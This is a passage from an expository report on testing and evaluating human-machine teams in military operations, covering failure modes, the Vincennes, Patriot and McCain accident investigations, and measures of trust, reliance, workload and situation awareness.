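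**Unplanned monitoring work.** A unit replaces the drivers of four supply lorries with software and assigns one supervisor to the convoy. Each lorry sends four help requests an hour, as its specification allows, and the supervisor resolves each one in three minutes, which is also within the standard. The requests take 48 minutes of every hour, leaving 12 for the radio, the map and checking for lorries that need help but haven't requested it, a task the staffing plan omits.

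A team can fail when the operator's authority does not match their responsibility. For example, an air-defence officer might be responsible for every launch but have only eight seconds to stop the system from firing, which is too little time to use that authority. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, distinguish a policy, such as requiring human authority over deadly force, from the arrangement that carries it out. A system that waits for approval and one that only permits a veto might both satisfy such a policy. In one arrangement in their minefield simulation, the AI could override a human's classification when its confidence was sufficiently higher. A real operator in that position could be blamed for the result even though the machine had replaced their classification.

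A team can fail when its operators have a wrong mental model, meaning a wrong idea of how the system works. For example, an engineer unit receives a map on which an aid has coloured some roads green. To the developers, green means that the model detected none of the mine types it was trained on. The soldiers take it to mean that the road is clear. The aid meets its specification and the soldiers read the map correctly, but the road still contains a plastic mine of a type the model was not trained on.

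**Mode confusion** occurs when the operator understands the system but is mistaken about its current setting. Suppose a console has one mode that recommends targets and another that engages them automatically. The night shift selects automatic engagement during an alarm and forgets to mention it at the handover. The day operator, believing that the console needs approval to engage, waits for a second report on an unidentified aircraft, and the console engages it. A test that starts each run with the console in a mode the operator knows cannot produce this failure.

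**Off-label use** is using the aid for a purpose, or in conditions, for which nobody tested it. For example, developers may have set a drone aid to flag even doubtful targets because its flags were only meant to direct a second camera. If a unit short of cameras sends the flags straight to the artillery, a mistaken flag that would have wasted a few seconds could lead to a strike on civilians. The National Academies committee considers it certain that even aids in ordinary service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Off-label use exposes aids to such conditions more often.

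### Why standard tests miss these failures

These failures appear only when both members work together under the time pressure, handovers or shortages that set them off. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a framework from IDA, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) therefore call for places to test people and autonomous machines together for emergent behaviour, which arises from their interaction. They want live tests as well as simulations. Singh and Szajnfarber's simulation, for example, used rules in place of people, including one that lowered a simulated human's demands on the AI after each correct decision. Such a model can compare working arrangements, but it can't reveal a habit that its designers didn't write into it.

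Even when an operational test uses real crews, they are usually under orders to use the system, because a crew that switched the aid off would use expensive range time without producing data about it. But testers then can't learn from the log whether the same crew would ignore the aid after a week of false flags. The order may also include checking every flag, which crews are likely to do when observed. The test would then record 36 hostile and 5 harmless objects, while the unit in service might get 43 and 39.

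A fairer test design would include some missions on which the crew may use the aid, ignore it or switch it off, and others on which they must use it. Porter and colleagues also recommend building data recording into these systems so that testers can learn from exercises and real missions. If those records included the operator's actions, testers could see what operators choose to do when no test order has decided for them.

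Scripted missions are also likely to contain far more hostile objects than crews would meet in service, because a test needs enough targets to be worth flying. Unchecked acceptance looks best when targets are plentiful, as the first row of the table shows. Crews know that something will happen during the test, and scriptwriters can include only the surprises they thought of. They may plant a decoy or cut a data link, but they are less likely to script a careless handover or a unit that puts the aid to a new use.

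Averages in a test report can hide failures. Suppose a crew confirms 5 harmless objects on each of nine quiet missions and 39 on a tenth, when a raid leaves no time for checks. The average is 8.4 per mission, within a limit of 10, even though the tenth mission most resembles war. Averaging over time can also hide improvement. Berger and colleagues found that only three of the ten studies with feedback reported how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial.

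Some aids may reach crews without such a test. The National Academies committee knew of only a few AI capabilities in major Air Force programmes, such as those from Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply AI to drone imagery. It found that these had been added outside the usual acquisition process, after the parent system was in service. Testers also have trouble finding the aids. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked programmes that involved AI to identify themselves, none replied, although the centre's own count of such programmes was several hundred.

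## What accident investigations found about crews and automated weapons

In three American accidents, crews and automated equipment failed together during operations. A cruiser shot down an airliner in 1988, missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and a destroyer turned into the path of a tanker in 2017. None of these systems used machine learning, but their operators, like those of AI systems, had to interpret the equipment's output and decide whether to act on it.

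### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers, displays and missiles. Its tapes held the aircraft's flight path and many of the operators' console actions, so Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the ship's data with what the crew remembered. His findings are in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

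The crew first misidentified the airliner. Aircraft transponders answer coded radio queries, and the airliner answered only in Mode III, which civil aircraft use but military aircraft can use too. An operator selected the airliner on his console as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. His query device did not follow the selected aircraft automatically, so it kept receiving signals from near the airport while the airliner flew away. It picked up a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably from a military aircraft on the ground whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's atmospheric conditions. The operator announced an F-14. The main Aegis computers, which matched each reply to a particular aircraft, had recorded only Mode III replies from the airliner.

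The altitude error came in the last minute. Captain William Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude in real time. The altitudes reported to him were correct until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles away. Then an operator began reporting that it was descending, although the Aegis data showed it climbing from about 11,000 feet to 13,500 feet, where the missiles hit it. The officer advising Rogers on air defence could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed on the spoken reports without doing so. He testified that he had no reason to doubt people he had found reliable. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

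Senior officers with the same tapes disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at the true altitude could still have attacked. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

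The reason for the false reports is also uncertain. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the operator was convinced he was watching an F-14 and unconsciously made the data fit. Fogarty also allowed for a simpler explanation, that the operator read out the shrinking distance and others mistook it for altitude. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a short history by the director of the Navy's historical office, gives a third explanation. The computer had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and given the old number to an American jet descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the American jet instead of the airliner.

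The timeline in the US Department of Defense report partly fits Cox's account. An operator called up track 4474 and found an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at about 450 knots, when its speed was about 380. But the distant jet was at 11,900 feet, well above the 7,800 feet that several of the crew remembered. Each explanation suggests a different remedy: training under stress (which the Navy later researched), stricter rules for spoken reports, or software that does not reuse track numbers so quickly.

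Earlier tests and exercises had given little warning. The ship held the highest readiness ratings, and investigators found no fault in Aegis that contributed to the accident. The crew had practised identifying attacking aircraft among other traffic near an air base in the Philippines. But the Navy had sent the ship to the Gulf at five days' notice, so it left one fleet exercise early and missed two others that normally prepared crews for the region. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to a new post beside him. The replacement had not finished qualifying for the old post, and Crist thought in hindsight that the change had removed a check on the reports.

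Fogarty recommended exercises in which some target drones fly like airliners close to simulated attackers. He also proposed an option to show altitude on the large screens and asked the Navy to study a query device that follows the selected aircraft. The Secretary of Defense also announced psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

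### Whether the crew distrusted Aegis

Kahn and colleagues contrast the Vincennes case with the Patriot cases, arguing that the Navy's training favoured human judgement while the Army's favoured the machine. They also state that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeat that claim and treat the Vincennes case as an example of algorithm aversion.

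The 1988 investigation does not support this reading. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that people still had to make that judgement. An operator labelled the airliner "unknown-assumed enemy" before the crew changed the label to F-14. Aegis correctly recorded the airliner's climb and its civil code, though the code did not rule out a military aircraft.

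There is also little sign that the crew distrusted their equipment. They believed the query device, and later believed their colleagues without looking at the display. They failed to use correct machine data, but this does not count as aversion to the machine. If a tester had asked them to rate their trust in Aegis, the scores might well have been high.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, knew that the Vincennes had called it an F-14, but he judged that it was no threat. According to Cox, he did not share his judgment with the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis system gave it a better picture than his own. The Sides shows that a crew could read the aircraft correctly, but its situation was different because it was not in a gunfight and the airliner was not flying straight at it.

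### The Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the invasion of Iraq it classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Patriot units shot down both aircraft, killing three airmen. According to MIT Technology Review, the operators' screen shows the computers' conclusions as icons. The icons don't show how good the evidence for those conclusions is.

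The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, which leave little time to decide, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. According to Kahn and colleagues, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, yet in some of the incidents the system was in a semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed the engagement, so requiring human approval did not prevent it.

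The commander of the Army's air-defence centre asked the Army Research Laboratory how its crews had come to this point. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports the findings. As engineers added automation over about 25 years, operators gradually went from running the system to supervising it. Designers and testers paid little attention to which tasks this left for the operators, or whether they could reasonably perform them. The Army kept training crews in fixed drills and often put inexperienced people in key posts. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had also encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question".

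Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also reports an Army briefing that said 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had weakened the skills officers needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft. The Defense Science Board said a battery could be "very much alone", with poor links to other radars and sometimes to its own headquarters. A crew that doubted an icon might therefore have had little to check it against.

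Earlier Patriot tests had exposed the central fault, unlike the exercises before the Vincennes deployment. Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown the software could misclassify aircraft. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the findings did not reach operator training, tactics or unit procedures. Exercises had also repeatedly shown that the coded signals used to recognise friendly aircraft performed poorly.

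The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, along with training that includes confusing situations and surprises they have not been briefed on. The crew of the USS Vincennes had full control and still fired, which is a reason not to rely on operator control alone. Hawley similarly argues that soldiers should make the final decision on Patriot, but that uncritically approving the machine's recommendation is not supervision. His team also recommended more expert crews and later took part in an operational test of new Patriot software.

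### USS John S. McCain, 2017

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August 2017, and ten sailors died. The accident involved the ship's steering, not a weapon. The Navy and the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, both investigated.

Sailors steered the McCain and set its speed from touch-screen consoles. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to do both, so he ordered a second sailor at the next console to take over the engines. The crew accidentally transferred the steering along with the engine controls. The helmsman found that his wheel did nothing and reported a loss of steering. The steering gear was working, but the other console now controlled it and the rudder had moved to the centre, so the ship began to swing left. When the captain ordered a lower speed, the second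 sailor slowed only one of the two propeller shafts because their controls were not linked, which sharpened the turn. The crew regained control after about three minutes, too late to avoid the tanker.

The McCain was using a backup manual mode that let one console take over steering without confirmation at the other. Some of the sailors on the bridge were on loan from a cruiser with different steering equipment, so their experience did not fully prepare them for the McCain's. The Safety Board found that the probable cause was weak Navy oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The Navy later decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers. Checking each console before the voyage would probably have revealed no fault, because the problem was the crew's mistaken beliefs about how the consoles were set.

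### What a test for over-reliance would have caught

Testers check for over-reliance by planting wrong outputs and counting how many the operators accept. In the Patriot case, they could show a friendly jet with a missile icon and see whether the crew fires. The same method might have caught the Vincennes crew's acceptance of the F-14 code, but it could not have caught the altitude error, because the altitude on the console was right. Reproducing that error requires a correct display, conflicting information from another source, and a crew too busy to compare the two.

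| Failure | What the equipment held | What the crew believed | A test that could reproduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, identity | A military code from another aircraft | The airliner was an F-14 | A query device left pointing at a busy airport |
| Vincennes, altitude | A steady climb | The aircraft was descending | A correct display and a false spoken report, during a gunfight |
| Patriot | A friendly aircraft classified as a missile | The classification was right | Planted misclassifications, without warning |
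| McCain | Steering assigned to the other console | The steering had failed | An unintended transfer of control, with sailors new to the ship |

A programme that tested only for the Patriot failure could make the altitude failure more likely, because a crew that rejected every output would score perfectly on the planted errors. Testers need to mix correct outputs with wrong ones and score crews both on accepting wrong outputs and on rejecting correct ones.

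### Uneventful days, memory and hindsight

These investigations describe failures that would be hard to invent for a laboratory test, such as a query device still set to receive signals from an airport that the aircraft has left. They also concern trained crews whose decisions had real consequences. But they show little about how often crews make such mistakes. Hawley gives Patriot's error rate as 18%, because two of the 11 engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft. As a share of all 41,000 coalition flights, the rate is about one in 20,000, although many of those flights may never have come within a battery's range.

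Neither figure shows how often operators accepted a wrong classification. If the software misclassified four friendly aircraft and the crews stopped two of the engagements, they caught half of the errors. If it misclassified 200 and they stopped 198, they caught 99%. Either case is consistent with the published accounts, which don't include a count of the misclassifications that crews stopped.

The Vincennes inquiry collected one statistic on uneventful days, a count of radio challenges to aircraft. In the month before the accident, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. Crews therefore had some reason to expect that an aircraft they challenged was military. The count does not cover how often crews misread an altitude when nobody fired.

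Witnesses' memories can also be unreliable. Several of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet, and one testified that he could not get the figure out of his mind. Fogarty found that the altitude another sailor remembered matched the aircraft's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was already falling into the sea. Without the tapes, investigators might have taken several similar memories as confirmation that the airliner was descending.

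Official accounts can also be incomplete. According to Cox, the Pentagon at first withheld the fact that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters. The full Defense Science Board study of Patriot is classified, and according to its published summary, the data were often insufficient "to pin down the exact causes of failure".

Hindsight makes the Patriot case look more certain than it was. Hawley writes that the general who ordered his study wanted to know how the branch had reached a point where the incidents were "almost inevitable". The general already suspected that crews lacked vigilance and trusted automation too much, and the researchers worked backwards from two known failures. Their explanation covers training and culture that many batteries presumably shared, but most of the roughly 60 batteries in Iraq shot down no friendly aircraft. It therefore explains why Patriot crews were vulnerable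 better than it explains why these particular crews fired. The strongest evidence against the system is the record of misclassification in earlier operational tests, because testers saw the fault before the shootdowns.

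## Measuring trust and reliance

In a test, researchers know which outputs were right and can log what the operator did with each one. They can then count the wrong outputs that operators stop, a figure missing from the published accounts of the Patriot shootdowns. Many use a trust questionnaire instead. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the available measures into self-report, behaviour and physiology.

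### Questionnaires

In the long-established trust checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, operators rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely") (HRI Scale Database, *Trust in Automation*, 2025). Five statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". Testers either score trust and distrust separately or reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and combine all 12. An operator who finds the aid both dependable and worrying gets a middling combined score, as does one with no opinion. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) therefore examined trust and distrust separately in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*.

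The database's reviewers found that the checklist met only 6 of 13 criteria for good scale design. Its developers did not define trust, and they reported no test of reliability (whether the items give consistent results) or validity (whether they measure what they are meant to). McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, later found the scale valid and reliable for AI in two studies, though 12 items are often too many for repeated use. Altering a questionnaire can easily invalidate it (*Systematic Review of the Use and Modification*, 2025), so testers who shorten or reword the scale themselves can no longer rely on those findings. Military testers may well be tempted to reword it, because the item "The system behaves in an underhanded manner" is a poor fit for software that detects lorries.

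The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which IDA researchers developed for defence use, avoids such wording. It has nine items, also rated from 1 to 7. Four items cover understanding (for example, "I understand the system's limitations") and five cover performance (for example, "The system performs the way it should"). In military-affiliated and civilian samples, Wojton, Porter and colleagues found that scores on the two parts predicted scores on related concepts, which is a weaker result than predicting people's behaviour.

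In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) tested whether TOAST trust scores predict reliance. They had 294 online workers sort pictures of live cartridges and empty cases, either by hand or with an automated helper that was 90% or 60% accurate. In the last round, participants chose a method for four pictures at a time, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each error. Their TOAST scores had almost no correlation (r = −0.03) with how strongly they moved to manual sorting as the penalty rose. With so many participants, this rules out all but a weak link. However, the result concerns sensitivity to penalties, so it leaves open whether the scores predict how often people use the helper. The scores did respond to the helper's quality, falling after the first round among people with the 60% version and holding steady among the others. The experiment does not support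 Porter and Fealing's recommendation, made three months earlier, to use TOAST to predict when operators would misuse or neglect a system.

General questionnaires may also miss what matters to soldiers in battle. In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire for armed drones and robots with advice from experienced soldiers. Some of its questions compare the machine with a "battle buddy". When the team analysed which answers went together, one of the four groups of items ran in the wrong direction. They concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

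### Behaviour

Behavioural measures come from logs of what operators do. The definitions below draw on *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a study by the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory.

| Measure | What testers record | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | How often the operator follows the aid's recommendation or prompt | The operator may have reached the same answer alone |
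| Delegation | How often the operator, without a prompt, gives the aid a task they could do by hand | An overloaded operator may delegate to an aid they distrust |
| Intervention | How often the operator overrides the aid or takes manual control | Overriding a correct output counts the same as catching an error |
| Time engaged | The share of the task time during which the aid is on | The operator may watch the aid closely or ignore it |
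| Response time | The delay between the aid's prompt or alert and the operator's action | A quick response may mean an easy case or an unchecked one |

Researchers often call several of these "reliance", which makes their results hard to compare. In one table, Ranes and colleagues define reliance as making no attempt to override the automation, even when it makes mistakes, but in their experiment they measure it as the time the automation is engaged. An operator who switches the automation on for one minute of a five-minute task and never overrides it would get the maximum score under the first definition and 20% under the second.

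For estimates on a continuous scale, researchers use the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between the advice and their first estimate. If an operator first judges a vehicle to be 10 km away, the aid's estimate is 14 km and the operator settles on 13 km, the weight is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. A high weight is good only if the aid's estimate was more accurate than the operator's first one.

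### Physiology

Researchers also record skin conductance, heart rate, eye movements and brain activity. These signals change from moment to moment, and testers can collect them without interrupting the task to ask questions. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* favours adding them to logs because they could help distinguish operators who accept a label out of trust from those who accept it despite their doubts.

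Physiological signals are hard to interpret as measures of trust. Lower skin conductance is associated with higher trust, according to the review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, but it also suggests lower mental load and emotional arousal. A quiet hour could therefore produce the same reading as growing trust. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley left physiological measures out of their trust analysis because the ones that suited aviation all tracked arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust. If a programme recorded only heart rates to meet the Pentagon manual's call for physiological assessments, it would learn little about whether its crews trusted the aid.

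*Trust in Automation Measures for Aeromedical Settings* (Ranes, Wilkins and colleagues, 2024) recommends 28 measures of trust in automation, recommends 23 with caution and rejects 6. Scientists rated the quality of the research behind each measure, and military pilots rated how well it would suit their work. The recommendations are a starting point, because few of the measures have been tested in operational conditions.

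### Right advice, wrong advice

None of the five behavioural measures accounts for whether the aid was right. To include that, testers sort each recommendation by whether it was right and whether the operator accepted it. Suppose an aid makes 100 yes-or-no judgements, such as "launcher" or "not a launcher", and 80 are right.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 76 | 4 (under-reliance) | 80 |
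| Wrong advice | 12 (over-reliance) | 8 | 20 |

The operator accepted 76 of the 80 correct recommendations (95%) and 12 of the 20 wrong ones (60%). With only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, so the team was correct on 76 + 8 = 84 of the 100 cases. The team therefore did better than the aid's 80%, even though the operator accepted most of the aid's errors.

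A second operator accepts 64 of the 80 right recommendations and none of the wrong ones. That team is also correct on 84 cases, but its errors all come from under-reliance. At dusk, the aid might be right only half the time. If both operators still accept right recommendations and reject wrong ones at the same rates, the first team's accuracy falls to about 68% (95% of 50 plus 40% of 50), while the second's rises to 90%. A tester who recorded only team accuracy in daylight would have had no warning of this difference.

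The rate at which operators accept wrong outputs is usually less certain than the rate at which they accept correct ones, because good aids make few errors. If operators accept 12 of 20 wrong outputs and the cases are independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Planting more wrong outputs in the test narrows that range.

Accepting advice is also different from being influenced by it. To separate the two, researchers have people answer first, then show them the advice and let them answer again. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), researchers limited their measure of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement, because cases where the person already agreed don't clearly signal reliance. Suppose the first operator had answered alone beforehand, and never abandoned an answer that matched the advice:

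| | Already agreed with the aid | Disagreed, then switched | Disagreed and kept own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 70 | 6 | 4 |
| Wrong advice | 9 | 3 | 8 |

The formulas in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) use only the last two columns. The operator's reliance on right advice is 6 ÷ (6 + 4) = 60%, and their self-reliance when the advice is wrong is 8 ÷ (8 + 3) = 73%. The operator switched from a correct answer to the aid's wrong one only 3 times. In the other 9 cases where the operator accepted wrong advice, they had already made the same mistake. Training people to doubt the aid would do little in those 9 cases, but a second sensor might help.

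Asking operators to answer before they see the AI's advice makes them form their own view, which they might not do in service. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this step-by-step procedure and 20 studied novices. Testers who want to keep the normal order of work can use a control group that gets no advice. Where needed for its datasets, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimated acceptance from how far the decisions of people with advice differed from those of people without it. This method gives an average for each case but can't identify which operators changed their minds.

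### The Army's study of 17 aviators

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley compared questionnaires with behaviour among 17 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,190 flight hours. Each completed four trials of about five minutes on a desktop simulator, doing four tasks at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and the simulator also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was about 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators completed a short questionnaire on their general tendency to trust technology. They rated their workload on a slider during the trials and completed the Jian checklist after each one.

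Aviators with a greater general tendency to trust technology gave higher scores on the checklist. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they kept the automation on, how often they delegated tasks or whether they followed prompts. Delegation depended more on the task. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, compared with 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring. They were also more likely to follow prompts when they reported a higher workload.

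Each 10% increase in automation use was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher, but with no detectable difference in how hard the aviators felt they were working. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation. The link with performance is hard to interpret because the aviators chose when to use the automation. Someone having a good trial may have used it differently, and the score included work that the automation did.

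The aviators used the automation about equally at 70% and 90% reliability. The researchers think the aviators may have considered both levels good enough. Five minutes with four tasks may also have been too short to notice the difference. The study did not separate accepted errors from accepted correct outputs, so it cannot show whether anyone over-relied on the automation.

With only 17 participants, the study is weak evidence that stated trust does not predict use. In a group that size, a simple correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, and an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 would require about 85 people. The study therefore makes a very strong link between stated trust and use unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that trust and reliance generally correlate positively,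 though the strength of the correlation varies widely. The simulator was also simpler than an aircraft, and the aviators risked nothing by trusting it. The study is good evidence that testers should measure use directly, but much weaker evidence that trust has no effect on use.

### Plotting reliance against performance

Calibration is how closely operators' reliance on an aid matches its performance, so testers need to measure both in several conditions. For example, two crews could use the drone aid in four kinds of weather and light, with the same number of labels in each.

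| Condition | Aid's accuracy | Labels crew A accepts | Labels crew B accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, noon | 95% | 94% | 76% |
| Haze | 85% | 84% | 74% |
| Dusk | 70% | 71% | 75% |
| Rain, night | 50% | 51% | 75% |

Both crews accept 75% of labels on average, which is also the aid's average accuracy. Testers can plot the aid's accuracy on the horizontal axis and the crew's acceptance rate on the vertical axis, with one point for each condition. Crew A's points lie close to the diagonal, where acceptance equals accuracy. Crew B's points form a nearly level line that is below the diagonal at noon and well above it on a rainy night. The Army aviators, who used the automation about equally at both reliability levels, would also have produced a nearly level line.

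A crew that accepted labels at random, at a rate equal to the aid's accuracy, would also land on the diagonal. Testers should therefore plot the share of right labels accepted and the share of wrong labels accepted as separate lines. A crew that can tell right labels from wrong ones will show a wide gap between the lines in every condition.

An average trust score of 5.3 out of 7 can't be compared directly with an accuracy of 75%, so it doesn't show whether trust is too high or too low. A single score also combines noon and night, which hides whether trust rises and falls with accuracy. Separate ratings after each condition would show this, but they would interrupt the crew more often. Testers could also ask operators how many of the next ten labels they expect to be correct at dusk, then compare the answers with the log.

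### Combining the measures

Response times, trust ratings and records of whether the operator inspected the image together help explain why an operator accepted a wrong label. If the operator accepted it within a second and gave the aid a high trust rating, they may not have seen a need to check. If they accepted it as quickly but gave the aid a low rating, time pressure or a unit rule is a likelier cause, in which case training them to be more sceptical would not help. A slow acceptance after zooming in suggests that they misread the image themselves. Evaluators can then test these explanations with interviews or recordings.

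Mezzacappa and colleagues combined questionnaires with focus groups, body cameras and audio recorders to study 114 soldiers at six events, from a tabletop exercise to live firing. They spent a month with one group, from before its training until after the exercises. They had not yet analyzed much of this material when they published. One live-fire event ended because all three drones had broken. After that, a usage log would have recorded no reliance, whatever the soldiers thought of the drones.

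## Measuring workload and situation awareness

Operators who accept a wrong label within a second may be too busy to check it, so testers also measure workload and situation awareness.

### The NASA Task Load Index

Testers usually measure workload with a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Sandra Hart of NASA's Ames Research Center developed it in the 1980s, and NASA now calls it the "gold standard" for subjective workload. According to NASA's manual for it, developing the index took three years and more than 40 experiments in laboratories, simulators and aircraft. An earlier version had nine scales, which the developers thought too many to use in a simulator or in service.

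After a task, the operator marks six scales, each of which gives a number from 0 to 100. The operator then looks at the 15 possible pairs of scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick a scale is its weight, so weights run from 0 to 5 and add up to 15. A drone operator might give these answers after a busy mission:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
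|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Time demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

The workload score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a 40 means the operator thought they had done fairly well. According to the manual, this order has confused some people. If the operator had read the scale backwards and marked 60, the workload score would have been about 69.

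Many researchers skip the weights, partly to save time. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that some justify this by the high correlation between weighted and unweighted scores in some studies. But a high correlation does not make the scores interchangeable. The plain average of the six ratings above is 52, so a tester who compared it with a weighted score from another programme would see a 14-point difference caused only by the weighting.

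The weights can also misstate how much each scale mattered. An operator whose choices are consistent always produces the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, in some order, so the most important scale counts for a third of the score even if the operator thinks that time pressure was nearly the whole problem. Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues point out in *Weight watchers* that weighting is meant for cases where the six dimensions differ noticeably in importance.

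The evidence behind the index is also weaker than its reputation suggests. HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) found a test of validity in the original work, but no measure of reliability and no test of whether the six scales belong together.

A score of 66 has no fixed meaning, and the manual sets no limit above which a task is too demanding. Testers learn more by having the same operators rate the task with and without the aid. In two simulations, the developers found that ratings given later, while watching a replay, correlated highly with ratings given at the time, so crews who cannot pause during a live mission can rate it afterward.

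### Secondary tasks and physiological signals

Workload ratings depend on what operators notice and are willing to admit. Testers can check them independently by adding a small secondary task, such as resetting a gauge whenever it reaches a limit, and telling operators to put the main task first. How quickly and accurately operators do the secondary task indicates how much capacity the main task leaves.

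Galster, Knott and Brown used this method with people who supervised four, six or eight simulated drones. Participants generally chose the right targets in the right order, and adding drones reduced their performance only slightly. But they monitored a second task significantly less well with eight drones than with four or six. If the researchers had scored only the targets, eight drones would have looked almost as manageable as four. The number of targets also affected perceived workload more than the number of drones did, so a requirement that specifies only the number of drones per person omits the factor with the larger effect on perceived workload.

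Giving crews an extra task to measure their workload can disrupt their main task. Testers can reduce this problem by scoring a task that crews already have, such as answering routine radio calls.

Physiological measures don't give the operator an extra task. As mental effort grows, heart rate tends to rise, the time between heartbeats tends to vary less and the pupils widen. But pupils also widen when a screen darkens, and heart rate also rises with movement or fear. Testers compare each operator's readings with that person's own resting level. The readings are most useful for finding when workload peaked, which can't be determined from a single rating at the end of a mission.

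### Too much work and too little

Overload can be understood as a shortage of time. In the airbase example, a six-minute raid left the operator time to check about one flag in five. Overloaded operators skip some tasks, do others less carefully, or focus on one screen and neglect the rest.

Underload harms performance more slowly than overload. An operator who watches an empty road for hours while the aid does the searching has little reason to look closely, and their attention drifts. When something happens, they first have to work out where the vehicles are and what the aid has been doing. Performance is therefore often best at a moderate workload.

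A low NASA-TLX score is ambiguous. A score of 20 could come from an operator whose aid has removed tedious work, or from one who has stopped following the mission. Programme offices usually count a drop in workload as a benefit, but it is one only if operators still know what is happening. The Army's aviators reported no detectable drop in workload even when they used more automation.

### SAGAT, SPAM and SART

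The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), devised by the engineer Mica Endsley, tests operators in a simulator. Testers freeze the mission at a moment the operator can't predict, blank the screens and ask questions. They might ask a drone operator where the convoy is (perception), which drone has too little fuel to finish its search (understanding) and which vehicle will reach the bridge first (projection). They then compare the answers with the simulator's record.

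The score is objective but depends partly on memory. A competent operator may not remember a drone's fuel level because they can look it up in a second. Repeated questions about fuel may also lead operators to watch the fuel gauge more closely than usual. The method also requires freezing the task, which is impossible with a real aircraft in flight.

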